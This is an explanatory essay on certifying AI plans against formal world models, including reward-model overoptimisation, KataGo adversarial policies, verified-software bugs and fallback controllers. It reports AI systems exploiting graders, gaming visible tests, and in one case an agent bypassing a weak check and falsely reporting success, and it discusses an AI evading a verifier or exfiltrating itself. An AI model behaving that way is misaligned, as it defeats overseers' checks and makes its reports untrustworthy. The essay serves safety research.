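If its assumptions are true, an over-approximating world model errs only by being too strict. A search cannot turn these errors into harm, because they only make the AI system avoid some harmless plans. This is an advantage of cautious limits over predictions, which can be wrong in either direction. If an assumption is false, though, the model may be too permissive, and a search can exploit the mistake. It therefore helps to rely on few assumptions and to check them well. For example, the limit on how much power a car charger can draw depends mainly on its wiring, which an electrician can inspect.

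Dalrymple and colleagues also want safety specifications that a policy can satisfy completely, so that the AI system gains nothing by pushing a safety score higher. This removes one reason to exploit the model's errors, but the system will still look for the cheapest schedule that passes. The cheapest schedules often lie at the edge of what the model allows, where a small error matters most.

### Does a stronger policy exploit a fixed evaluator more?

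The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), which examines reward models, neural networks that score a language model's answers. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for human judgement, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its outputs. They then optimised language models to score well with a proxy and tracked how the score from the large reward model changed.

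The proxy's score kept going up, while the true score rose and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one that the proxy liked best, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers away from the original ones. The score peaks at d = α/2β and declines after that. Larger proxies gave a higher peak. The size of the language model mattered less. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with, but it did not overoptimise noticeably more.

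Pan and colleagues (2022) got a less comforting result in simulated tasks such as traffic control, where more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites both papers for the view that stronger optimisation and more capable models can widen the gap between the proxy and what people want.

Later work with language models mostly finds that more capable policies do better on the true measure but still exploit the evaluator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the grader. GPT-4o-mini gave all three similar scores. A panel of three much stronger models gave the larger policies higher scores, but policies of every size exploited GPT-4o-mini's grading. *SpecBench* (2026) compared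 coding agents on tests they could see and tests they could not. Nearly all did well on the visible tests. Stronger agents had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test scores, but even the strongest had some gap.

So greater capability does not reliably make exploitation worse, at least on average. This is only mildly reassuring for certification. A capable coding agent often passes visible tests by writing good code, because that is the easiest way for it to pass. But a certifier has to worry about cases where an unsafe plan scores better than any safe one, or where the AI system is trying to get the unsafe plan to pass, and average quality is weak evidence about those cases.

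### Superhuman players with a blind spot

Research on the board game Go suggests that making an evaluator as capable as the system it judges would not be enough to prevent exploitation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

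The attacking program played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo treated as secure until it was too late to save the group. People later learned to use the same trick without a computer's help. A follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tried three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

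KataGo lost at Go to an attacking program that was far less capable at the game. A world model that matched an AI system's overall ability could have similar blind spots, and the AI system would be much better at searching for them than the attacking program was. Matching the AI system's ability is therefore not sufficient for safety, whether or not it is necessary. By contrast, a short program that applies the rules of Go cannot foresee a capture, but it will never be wrong about whether a group has just been captured, however strange the position.

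### Judging a plan by the worst plausible model

One remedy is to judge each plan by whichever model in a credal set predicts the worst outcome for it. Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of the plan that became Safeguarded AI, relies on this remedy and also proposes training policies in a simulator that searches for the worst outcomes the set allows.

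Nate Soares of MIRI set out what this would require in a comment on the draft. For any harmful policy that an unfriendly AI might hope to get approved, at least one model in the set has to predict the harm, so that the policy fails in the worst case and cannot be proven safe. But the set must not be so pessimistic that every reasonable policy fails too. Soares described this as the key hope of the plan, without defending it, and pointed out that an AI capable of finding a suitable policy would also be putting adversarial pressure on the theorem. He thought that if the idea worked, there should be a toy example of it, and reported that Dalrymple seemed to agree.

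Soares's condition is weaker than requiring the world model to be as capable as the AI system. No single model has to be right about every plan, and a model that predicts one harm may be useless for predicting anything else. But at least one model has to predict each harm, because a mixture's probability of harm is an average of its members' probabilities and so cannot exceed the highest of them.

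Extra models help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each wrongly approve 10 of 10,000 harmful plans. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve a given harmful plan is about one in a billion. If all three learned from the same records and have the same gap in their knowledge, they may approve the same 10 plans, in which case the extra models add no protection. The LessWrong critic argued that a large collection of neural networks trained in the same way is likely to contain the same misleading correlations as a single network. Skalse agreed that small collections do not seem to help very much in practice, but thought that a better approximation to all the plausible models might.

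Cohen and Hutter developed a theory of such caution in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent assigns a probability to each of its world models and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. It selects models from the most probable down until their total probability passes a chosen level, say 99%, then follows the policy whose worst result across those models is best. It can also let a mentor, such as a human, make a decision instead.

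Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even if the designers did not think of it. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. The first result holds because two models that differ only in what they predict after an unprecedented event fit past records equally well. If one of them predicts a disaster, the agent has no evidence against it and avoids causing the event. The agent also avoids harmless new events for the same reason.

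The theorems assume that the agent's models include the true world and enough disastrous variants of it. They also assume unlimited computing power.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The guardrail blocks an action if an upper bound on its probability of harm is too high. The difficulty is finding a bound that holds when nobody knows which model is true. Bengio has since proposed a non-agentic AI for this kind of guardrail role.

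Suppose the true model starts with probability p. Evidence can mislead, so this probability may fall for a while, but it is unlikely to fall very far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δp, where δ is now the risk of error that the designers accept. This holds even if the observations depend on one another and on what the AI system has done. Now multiply each model's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts. The true model's product cannot exceed the largest product in the set, so

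P(harm) ≤ max [ P(model | data) × P(harm | model) ] / (δp),

where the maximum is over all the models.

If p is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the divisor is 0.0005. A rival model with a probability of only 1 in 1,000, in which the plan causes harm half the time, then raises the limit to 1, which rules nothing out. Once evidence has reduced that rival's probability to 1 in a million, it contributes only 0.001. So the guardrail may block almost everything at first and become useful only as evidence makes the more alarming models improbable. The true model will eventually dominate if the observations are independent and come from the same source, but an AI system that keeps doing new things does not produce such data.

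Bengio and colleagues also tried such guardrails on a simulated slot machine with several arms that could "explode". More cautious settings reduced both the number of explosions and the agent's winnings. The set of possible models was small enough for exact calculation, which would not be true of a realistic world model.

Both papers avoid exploitation by assuming that the set of models includes a true model of the world. This assumption is stronger than parity, because a true model predicts at least as well as any AI system. In theory, including every possible computer program would satisfy it, but nobody could then calculate the probabilities. Soares's condition is weaker, because a crude model can register a harm even if it is wrong in other respects. But no theorem guarantees that a set of crude models will meet that condition.

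### How many models can have a veto?

The LessWrong critic doubted that such a system could ever approve anything. If covering the possibilities takes a million models rather than five, a system that is cautious about all of them might reject every action.

Suppose each model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless plan, independently of the others. The plan passes 99.995% of the time with five models, but only about once in 22,000 attempts with a million. The formula from Bengio and colleagues also allows for a large number of models. If the true model starts with a probability of 1 in a million and δ is 0.05, its probability may fall to 1 in 20 million, and up to 20 million models could be at least that probable.

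Skalse used the example of the randomly picked building to argue, in reply to this doubt, that models that disagree about almost everything can still agree on the property that matters. On the grid, a million models might disagree about the trains, the football and the rumours while all of them limit a car charger to 7 kilowatts. A schedule that is safe at 7 kilowatts per charger would then be safe in all of them. With a new drug, the models would disagree about whether it is poisonous, which is what the specification is about, so the verifier would have to refuse approval until experiments had eliminated the models in which it is poisonous.

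## What about effects for which the model has no variable?

The models in a credal set can also share the more basic fault of having no variable for the thing that goes wrong. Suppose an AI system can vary the power draw of car chargers many times a second. One of its schedules keeps the total load and all the voltages within their limits, but makes the load rise and fall at the natural twisting frequency of a nearby turbine's steel shaft. The twisting builds up and the shaft cracks. The world model describes loads and voltages but not shafts, so the verifier approves the schedule.

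If the only problem were a wrong number in the model, the builders could widen the safety margins, for example by keeping every voltage 10% away from its limit instead of 5%. This does not help with the shaft, because wider margins only make the verifier reject more schedules for their voltages. A small ripple in the load at the wrong frequency can pass under any margin that lets useful schedules through.

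Under the formal definition of a world model, each probability distribution that the model returns divides a total of 1 among the states in S, the model's list of possible states. If no state in S includes a cracked shaft, every distribution gives a cracked shaft a probability of zero, so the worst-case probability is also zero. Adding more distributions doesn't change this, because they divide probability among the same states.

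Leaving out a variable is sometimes harmless. Let x stand for everything in the model and z for everything outside it, and suppose that after action a the real value of x is

x′ = f(x, a) + e(z, a),

where f is the model's prediction and e is the effect of whatever the model omits. If e is never larger than w, the builders can add a margin of w to each prediction, and the resulting limits on x hold whatever z does. That is why the grid model can do without the trains and the football. The method fails if e can exceed w, or if the harm happens in z itself, as it does with the shaft.

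Harm in z is also harder to notice. Operators who compare the model with the grid while the AI system runs will see that a voltage is wrong, but they are unlikely to be measuring something nobody thought to list.

The builders could add a catch-all state called "something else goes wrong". The verifier would then need an upper limit on the probability of that state under every policy. Past records supply a limit only for policies like those already used. If the verifier has no grounds for a limit below 1, it has to reject every policy.

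### Bugs in verified software

Software provides a good record of how such omissions happen, because engineers have published many machine-checked proofs and others have then looked for bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and comes with a proof that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense.

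They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs.

Several of the bugs came from ordinary events that the proofs did not allow for. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but Chapar sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, and a duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi's shim layer relied on each request arriving in one piece, and the server crashed when one did not. Network engineers already know that messages get lost and split, so including these facts did not require a more capable model. This counts somewhat against the parity claim.

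Fonseca and colleagues then built tests for the interface, where a few hundred lines of code contained important assumptions about the rest of the system. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers designed them with those bugs in mind, so this is weak evidence that the tests would find unknown ones. The sample is also small, and the study may have missed other kinds of fault because it concentrated on source code and specifications.

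Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, show a similar pattern. In 2011, researchers reported on three years of testing eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in all eleven and reported 325 in total. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. Six of the bugs in CompCert made it produce wrong code, and all six were in a front end that the proof did not cover. Two others came from its model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected the faulty instructions, so no wrong program resulted. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle part, though they had found bugs in that part of every other compiler.

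A later case is more worrying for certification. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reports that CompCert's account of certain instructions left out some of the registers, the processor's small internal stores, that those instructions overwrite. This apparently never caused wrong code, because CompCert kept no lasting values in those registers. But if a developer had added a well-known optimisation that relied on one of them, the compiler would have produced wrong code for two types of processor, and every proof would still have succeeded. An omission that is harmless under the present policy can become harmful under a more efficient one, and people want powerful AI systems because such systems find more efficient policies.

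The specification determines which omissions matter. CompCert's proof concerns a program's results and has no variable for how long each instruction takes. Monniaux and Boulmé think the timing tables in one extended version of CompCert probably contain mistakes, but on the processors it supports, these mistakes can only make programs slower. The same mistakes would be serious in a tool that had to guarantee a maximum running time.

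### Two correct proofs with a gap between them

WPA2, the protocol that has protected most Wi-Fi connections, has two main parts. In the first, called a handshake, a device and a router agree on a secret key. In the second, they encrypt their traffic using the key and a counter, which must never repeat a value while the same key is in use. In 2005, researchers published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure if the counter never repeats.

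In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key a second time, which reset the counter and could expose the traffic. The attack did not contradict either proof, because the key stayed secret and the encryption proof assumed that the counter would not repeat. Matthew Green (2017), in *Falling through the KRACKs*, explained that people had looked closely at the two parts but apparently not at how they were connected. The model behind the handshake proof had no variable for when or how often a device installs its key. A wider margin on the variables it did have, such as a key twice as long, would not have helped.

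Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures to repair the protocol, and the IEEE, which is responsible for the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens showed ways around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to reveal the attacks. The standard is more than three thousand pages long, and some details they had to include, such as a power-saving sleep mode, look irrelevant to security. They also dropped the usual assumption of perfect cryptography so the model's attacker could exploit a repeated counter. Within this model, they proved that some of the later countermeasures are sufficient.

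Cremers and colleagues knew what to add because Vanhoef had already found the attack. He was rereading a familiar piece of code and wondered what would happen if one line ran twice. This did not take superhuman ability, yet the gap had lasted for twelve years after the proof. The new model may also have a gap, and no proof within the model could rule that out.

Even a complete model of a program leaves out the machine that runs it. Proofs about software normally assume that a stored value stays the same until an instruction changes it. But in some densely packed memory chips, heavy activity in one place can disturb the electric charge nearby and alter data without any instruction to do so. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

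### Blind search and unmodelled physics

The people who found these flaws understood the systems they studied, but two experiments with electronic circuits show that a search can exploit unmodelled physics without any understanding.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a procedure based on natural selection to configure a reprogrammable chip so that it could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The procedure tested each configuration on the real chip, kept those that came closer to the goal and varied them to produce the next generation. After thousands of generations, it had a working circuit in a 10-by-10 block of cells, with no clock to keep its parts in step and no external components. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes that some parts that looked unnecessary were essential. Certain cells had no path to the rest of the working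 circuit, but fixing them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse, so they must have affected it by some route other than the intended connections. In a purely digital model of the chip, those cells would have made no difference.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a similar surprise in 2002. They were using this kind of search to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits instead worked as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Few people would think to include those computers in a model of an oscillator.

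Both searches tested their candidates on real hardware, so an effect that nobody had modelled could still improve a candidate's score. If a search tests plans only in the certifier's world model, an effect missing from the model cannot improve a plan's score. The search may still find a plan that relies on such an effect by accident, especially where the cheapest plans work the equipment hardest. But a powerful AI system will probably have learned a lot from real data, and may have picked up regularities that the model's builders don't know about. Preventing the system from experimenting on the world would reduce the risk but make the system less useful.

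Isolation is itself a physical assumption that can be false. Security researchers have shown that computers with no network connection between them can still exchange data through heat or sound.

### Limits that need no list of effects

Defenders of the bounding reply can answer that some limits hold without any list of effects, just as the 80-decibel rule needs no list of songs. A weight on a spring is a simple case. Stretching a spring of stiffness k by a distance x stores energy ½kx². If the weight and spring start with a total energy E and nothing adds to it, then at all later times

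|x| ≤ √(2E/k).

With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point, and we can know this without simulating the motion.

Such limits differ in what they rest on, and this determines which policies they cover.

| Basis | Example | Policies covered | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law and channel capacity | A battery cannot release more energy than it holds | All | There is a second battery that nobody noticed |
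| Hardness of a computation | Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key | Those of an opponent with limited computing power and mathematical knowledge | The opponent finds a faster method |
| Statistical regularity | Households rarely charge all their cars at once | Those that resemble past policies | A new policy changes people's behaviour |

The wiring of the forty thousand chargers limits their combined draw to 280 megawatts. Records might show that no more than a fifth have ever run at once, which would suggest a limit of 56 megawatts. With the lower limit, the verifier could approve many more schedules, but that limit holds only because the owners decide separately when to charge. An AI system that sets the price of electricity could lead them all to plug in at the same moment. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related danger for safety specifications, Goodhart's law, by which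 a proxy for harm may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for the proxy.

Cryptographic limits are more reliable because they apply whichever plan the opponent chooses, but they still depend on how capable the opponent is. RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, is secure only if nobody can feasibly find the prime factors of a very large number. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, mathematicians developed the number field sieve, which factors very large numbers much faster than earlier methods. Partly because of it, standards bodies have phased out 1024-bit RSA keys, which were once common.

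The safe key length therefore depends on the best factoring method the opponent knows. A certifier that relies on a cryptographic limit needs some idea of how good the AI system is at mathematics, so something like the parity claim applies here too. The limit holds only if the system cannot solve a problem that no one else has solved. Longer keys protect against faster computers, but a sufficiently good new factoring method could make the extra length useless.

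One kind of encryption does not have this weakness. If two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, the encrypted text is equally consistent with every message of that length. Greater capability doesn't help an eavesdropper work out the message, so this limit covers every policy, as physical limits do. But the two people have to share very long keys and, as with WPA2, make sure they never use a key twice.

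### Which harms can physics rule out?

Physical limits work best against harms that require a large amount of something measurable, such as energy or data. Suppose the worry is that an AI system will copy itself to another computer, and that the copy would take up a terabyte even after compression. Its only connection is a telephone-quality line with a bandwidth B of 3,000 hertz, on which the signal S is a thousand times as strong as the noise N. The capacity of the line is

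C = B log₂(1 + S/N) ≈ 30,000 bits per second.

Sending a terabyte over the line would take about eight and a half years, however cleverly the system encoded it. But sending a stolen password would take only a few thousandths of a second, so limiting how much data the system can send does not bound the damage that data can do.

Physics is much less help when a small cause has a large effect. A match can burn down a forest because most of the energy is already in the trees. Energy is still conserved, but a limit that includes the energy in the trees is too high to rule out the fire. A virus weighs almost nothing and multiplies using its host's materials, and a persuasive message needs hardly any energy. To exclude these harms, the builders would have to show that the AI system cannot reach the trigger, or rely on one of the weaker kinds of limit.

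The calculation for the telephone line also assumes that there is no other way out. Physics sets a limit for all signals together, including those that nobody has thought of. For a receiver at room temperature, each bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, since the signal has to stand out from thermal noise. A box that leaks one joule therefore cannot leak more than about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. But a terabyte is less than 10¹³ bits, so this limit is vacuous too. To tighten it, the builders have to show that almost no energy escapes as radio waves, sound, heat or fluctuations in the power supply, which again requires a list of channels.

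### Can anyone check the physics?

A physical limit holds only if the laws are right and the builders applied them to the right object. The laws are the smaller worry. Dalrymple and colleagues think the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and note that quantum gravity, which physicists do not yet understand, appears irrelevant to present-day AI systems. Accelerator experiments have tested the known laws at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

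Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that the specification forbid the AI system from leaving the domains where the theories hold. The proof can use a theory to show that the world stays where the theory is true without being circular, because it can work by induction, like the rule for following distances. If the system starts inside the domain, the theory is reliable for the next step, and the proof shows that this step also ends inside.

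People can apply a limit based on the conservation of energy without calculating the details. Such a limit therefore largely avoids the sceptics' objection that engineers mostly use approximations, often fitted to experiments, so a discrepancy with the fundamental laws in something as ordinary as the freezing of water might go unnoticed.

Mistakes about the object are much more common. None of the failures in verified software came from an error in the laws of physics. Faulty memory chips and evolved radios obey those laws, but somebody's simplified description of the hardware was false.

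Engineers can sometimes design a system so that a simplified description of it is true. Chip designers use a clock partly to give signals time to settle before the next part of the circuit reads them, which keeps most of the physical details left out of the description from affecting the result. Thompson's circuit had no clock and so lacked this protection. A certifier could reject any design that doesn't follow the usual design rules, but this would exclude some unusually efficient circuits.

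Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal, in which sensors, memory and processors would each come with a physics-based proof that they meet their specifications. A built-in procedure would reveal any failure or tampering, and a device could erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. Proofs about larger systems would build on the proofs about their parts. Every proof would still depend on facts about a particular object, for instance that a shield is as thick as the drawing shows or that a fuse melts at its rated current. An inspector can check such facts one at a time with fairly simple instruments, but no instrument can show that the list of things to inspect is complete.

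## How much useful work can a conservative certifier approve?

A certifier that refuses every plan never approves an unsafe one, but it is useless, so another version of the parity claim may still be true. Perhaps a crude model can keep people safe, but only a model about as capable as the AI system can do this while letting the system do most of the work people want from it.

The share of harmless plans that a certifier refuses is a poor measure of what caution costs. Suppose the existing controls run the grid for £130,000 an evening, the cheapest safe schedule would cost £100,000, and the cheapest schedule the verifier can approve costs £104,000. The operators still save £26,000 of a possible £30,000, even if the verifier refuses 999 of every 1,000 safe schedules. If S is the set of safe plans, C the set of plans that the verifier approves, and V(π) the value of plan π, the cost of caution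 is

max{V(π) : π in S} − max{V(π) : π in C}.

A capable AI system can help by searching C for plans that are both valuable and easy to approve. The certifier's caution severely limits useful work only when C contains nothing much better than what people already do.

### Code with an undiscovered flaw

The LessWrong critic thought this would happen with computer code. The example came from another reader of Dalrymple's plan, who imagined a very modest specification requiring that a user can always see on a screen which Python program the computer is running. An AI system could break this rule by using a zero-day (a security flaw unknown to the software's makers) to make the screen show something false. The reader asked whether the world model would have to know every such flaw, or whether people would have to verify the whole computer, including its hardware. If verified computers cost much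 more than ordinary ones, that would count against Dalrymple's estimate that the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

A supporter of the plan answered that the certifier rejects any action for which it cannot rule out a flaw, so the model does not have to recognise one. Each rejection also counts against the AI system during training, so it learns to prefer simpler actions that are easier to verify. The reader agreed that judging single actions should be easier than judging whole computers, because it only requires showing that a particular action is extremely unlikely to exploit a flaw, not that the computer has none. But the reader doubted that any such approach would soon be competitive, and the supporter conceded that nobody knew how much people could ask an AI system to do under such rules.

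In the discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, the critic thought that caution would not help, because telling flawed code from safe code would probably take nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has. A cautious model that could not tell them apart would have to reject all code.

This seems right for a certifier that receives only a program. Training the system to write simpler code helps only if the certifier can recognise simple code as safe. But the system can supply a proof that its code has no flaw of a given kind, and checking a proof takes far less skill than writing one. The certifier then refuses any code that comes without a proof, which includes nearly all the software in use today. The amount of useful work it can approve depends on how much software AI can write, or rewrite, with proofs.

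### Software that comes with a proof

The amount of useful work a conservative certifier can approve has grown quickly. For decades, people had to write correctness proofs by hand, which *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) identifies as the main reason verified software is rare. The paper's method has an ordinary coding agent write the complete proof of a lemma, an intermediate step in a larger proof.

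In early 2025, Ammann cited a rise in AI scores from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems in computer-checkable form, as evidence that AI would help. By September 2026, researchers were using many AI agents in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the level of the processor. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), the proof development runs to 1.6 million lines. People don't need to read most of them, because a proof checker validates them. Benchmarks have also become more ambitious. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole verified repositories, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs.

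A proof need not make a program slower, at least if the program is compact and has a precise purpose. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new proof checker for Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Claude wrote the checker and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. On Lean's main mathematical library, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that agents in another project built a verified checker for a common type of logical certificate, and that it is as fast as the fastest unverified one. Verifying a desktop operating system with a web browser is a much larger job.

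Some defects survive verification, as they did in older verified systems. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and verified, including an encoder that was correct for only one setting of its parameters and a key calculation that passed every check despite having its parts in the wrong order. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. A certifier that relies on such proofs needs specifications that define exactly what the code must do, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that human attention should now go to those specifications.

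Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program-testing tool, broadly supports AI-written verified software. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that explicit programs will not beat machine learning at what it does best, so some risky work will always fall outside formal verification. Recognising a tumour in a scan is a plausible example, since nobody can specify precisely what a tumour looks like.

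The software example supports the parity claim less now than when the critic raised it. A small proof checker can approve code that a much more capable system wrote, provided someone can state what "no flaw" means for that code.

### Screening for viruses

Virus screening is a harder test for a conservative certifier than program verification, because we can't redesign human biology to make a proof easier, the way programmers can rewrite a program until its proof succeeds.

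An essay critical of formal verification argued that predicting how a new virus will affect a person requires simulating the virus and the entire body over several years. A body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Ammann replied that a full simulation would be necessary for an exact prediction, such as how often a patient will cough, but not for a guarantee that a virus cannot infect anyone. Showing that the virus cannot enter human cells is enough for that guarantee.

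Ammann's reply answers the point about simulation, but Hatfield-Dodds's objection about missing knowledge is harder to answer. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds criticises an earlier proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, and says such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Ammann's specification is much narrower than that proposal, but it still depends on biologists knowing every way into a cell. It also leaves out genetic material that reaches cells without a virus, a possibility raised in the critical essay.

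Caution also blocks an unusually large share of useful work here. Many gene therapies work by entering cells, so a rule against entry excludes them because of the property that makes them useful. A more capable AI system can't solve this by searching for a version the certifier would approve, as it can with a grid schedule.

Ammann suggests recovering some of the lost value by preparing a treatment for each potential threat in advance and refusing only the products for which no treatment is possible, but accepts that this is beyond current capabilities. The plan would also require knowing that the treatments work, which takes much more knowledge of biology than the original rule. Each exemption would require additional knowledge, roughly as the parity claim predicts for a specification whose dangerous and useful cases share a mechanism.

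### If people might do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour as nondeterministic. This keeps the model sound without having to model human psychology, but the verifier may then be unable to approve anything.

Suppose an AI system writes emails to an electricity company's customers, and the world model treats every response to every email as possible. In that model, a customer could set fire to a substation after receiving a bill reminder, a blank email, or no email. A specification that forbids fires would therefore rule out every policy, including doing nothing.

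Comparing the email with doing nothing does not help by itself. If the probability of a fire can be anywhere from 0 to 1 both with and without the email, the email might raise it by as much as 1. To approve the reminder, the builders would have to assume something like "a polite reminder raises the probability of arson by at most one in a billion". That is very likely true of reminders people have sent before, but it is much less certain for an email that a superhuman system has optimised for some purpose.

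Full nondeterminism works better if engineers can limit the effects of people's choices. Suppose an AI system sets the price of charging a car, and the local network can carry 200 megawatts of charging. The model allows for all forty thousand chargers running at once at any price, which would draw 280 megawatts, so the verifier refuses every price. If the company installs a controller that never lets more than 28,500 chargers run together, the total stays below 200 megawatts, though some drivers will occasionally have to wait. The verifier can then approve every price, even though the model still contains no information about why people charge their cars.

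Ammann's doubts about problems that depend on individual people do not apply where those people's actions average out, roughly as in the law of large numbers. If each of the forty thousand households charges with a probability of 0.2, independently of the rest, the average number charging at once is 8,000 with a standard deviation of 80, so 8,400 would be extremely unlikely. If households respond to a shared price signal or a rumour, their choices are no longer independent and this limit no longer holds.

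No device limits a sentence's effect on a reader the way a controller limits a charger. Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. One critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI systems only where they could prove that an answer was correct and unique. This is the right question, but there is no good estimate. Much office work is largely writing to other people, so the fraction could be fairly small even if every engineering bound worked perfectly.

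### The robot factory

The LessWrong critic proposed a test that involves little conversation, namely whether anyone could build and run a provably safe factory that makes robots. The critic found this quite implausible, and considered such a factory roughly the minimum that AI would have to manage under the scheme to be useful.

How much useful work a conservative certifier can approve depends on what the certificate covers. Suppose the specification for a factory requires that no moving machine hit a person. Engineers can put the machines behind fences and cut the power whenever a gate opens. The world model then needs to include each machine arm's reach and stopping time, but does not have to predict what the factory is making. This safeguard resembles the limit on following distances, and it would probably let the factory run at close to full speed if people rarely had to go inside the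 fences.

A specification that covers the robots after they leave the factory is far more demanding. The robots will work in homes, near children and stairs, and their software could contain a flaw or a hidden instruction. Proofs about the software can rule out some of these problems, but someone still has to specify what a safe household robot should do when a toddler grabs its arm or its owner asks for help with something dangerous.

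The critic was also thinking of superhumanly efficient factories designed by a superhuman system. Such a design might use unfamiliar materials or processes, and a certifier that accepts only familiar ones would reject it. The factories it approved would be safe and useful, but perhaps no more efficient than those people could design. So the example supports the parity claim only for the most ambitious version of the task.

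### Approval for short periods

Defenders can reduce what the world model must cover in several ways, the simplest of which is to approve less at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. Limits that become too loose to be useful over a hundred steps may still be tight over ten. Ammann notes that a shorter period is easier to verify but requires the next approval sooner.

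Using a shorter period helps only with harms that appear within that period. Suppose a schedule that runs a transformer hot uses up 0.3% of its insulation's life every evening, when the normal figure is 0.01%. The transformer will wear out in about 11 months instead of 27 years, even though almost every evening's certificate that it will not fail that night is correct. If the builders know about the wear, they can fix this by adding a variable for it and limiting the wear allowed each evening. A shorter period also doesn't help with an action that takes a second and can never be undone.

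Short approvals also require that the AI system can be stopped safely when the period ends. A system may keep the voltage within its limits all evening but empty every battery by seven o'clock, when its approval ends, leaving the operators with no way to avoid a blackout five minutes later.

### Controllers that keep a way out

Control engineers deal with this by requiring that a backup could still take over safely. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller runs a machine while a monitor watches it, and a simpler controller takes over if danger approaches. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

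The design in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) depends on two definitions. A state is admissible if it violates no safety condition. It is recoverable if the backup controller could take over from that state and keep every later state admissible. A car doing 108 km/h one metre from a wall is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but that state is not recoverable.

The verifier therefore only needs to know that the next state will be recoverable, whatever the capable controller plans to do later. Suppose the grid's largest possible shortfall is 30 megawatts and a reserve power station takes half an hour to start. The operators can then recover as long as the batteries hold at least 15 megawatt-hours. The controller can use the rest of the charge freely, but it can never sell those 15 megawatt-hours.

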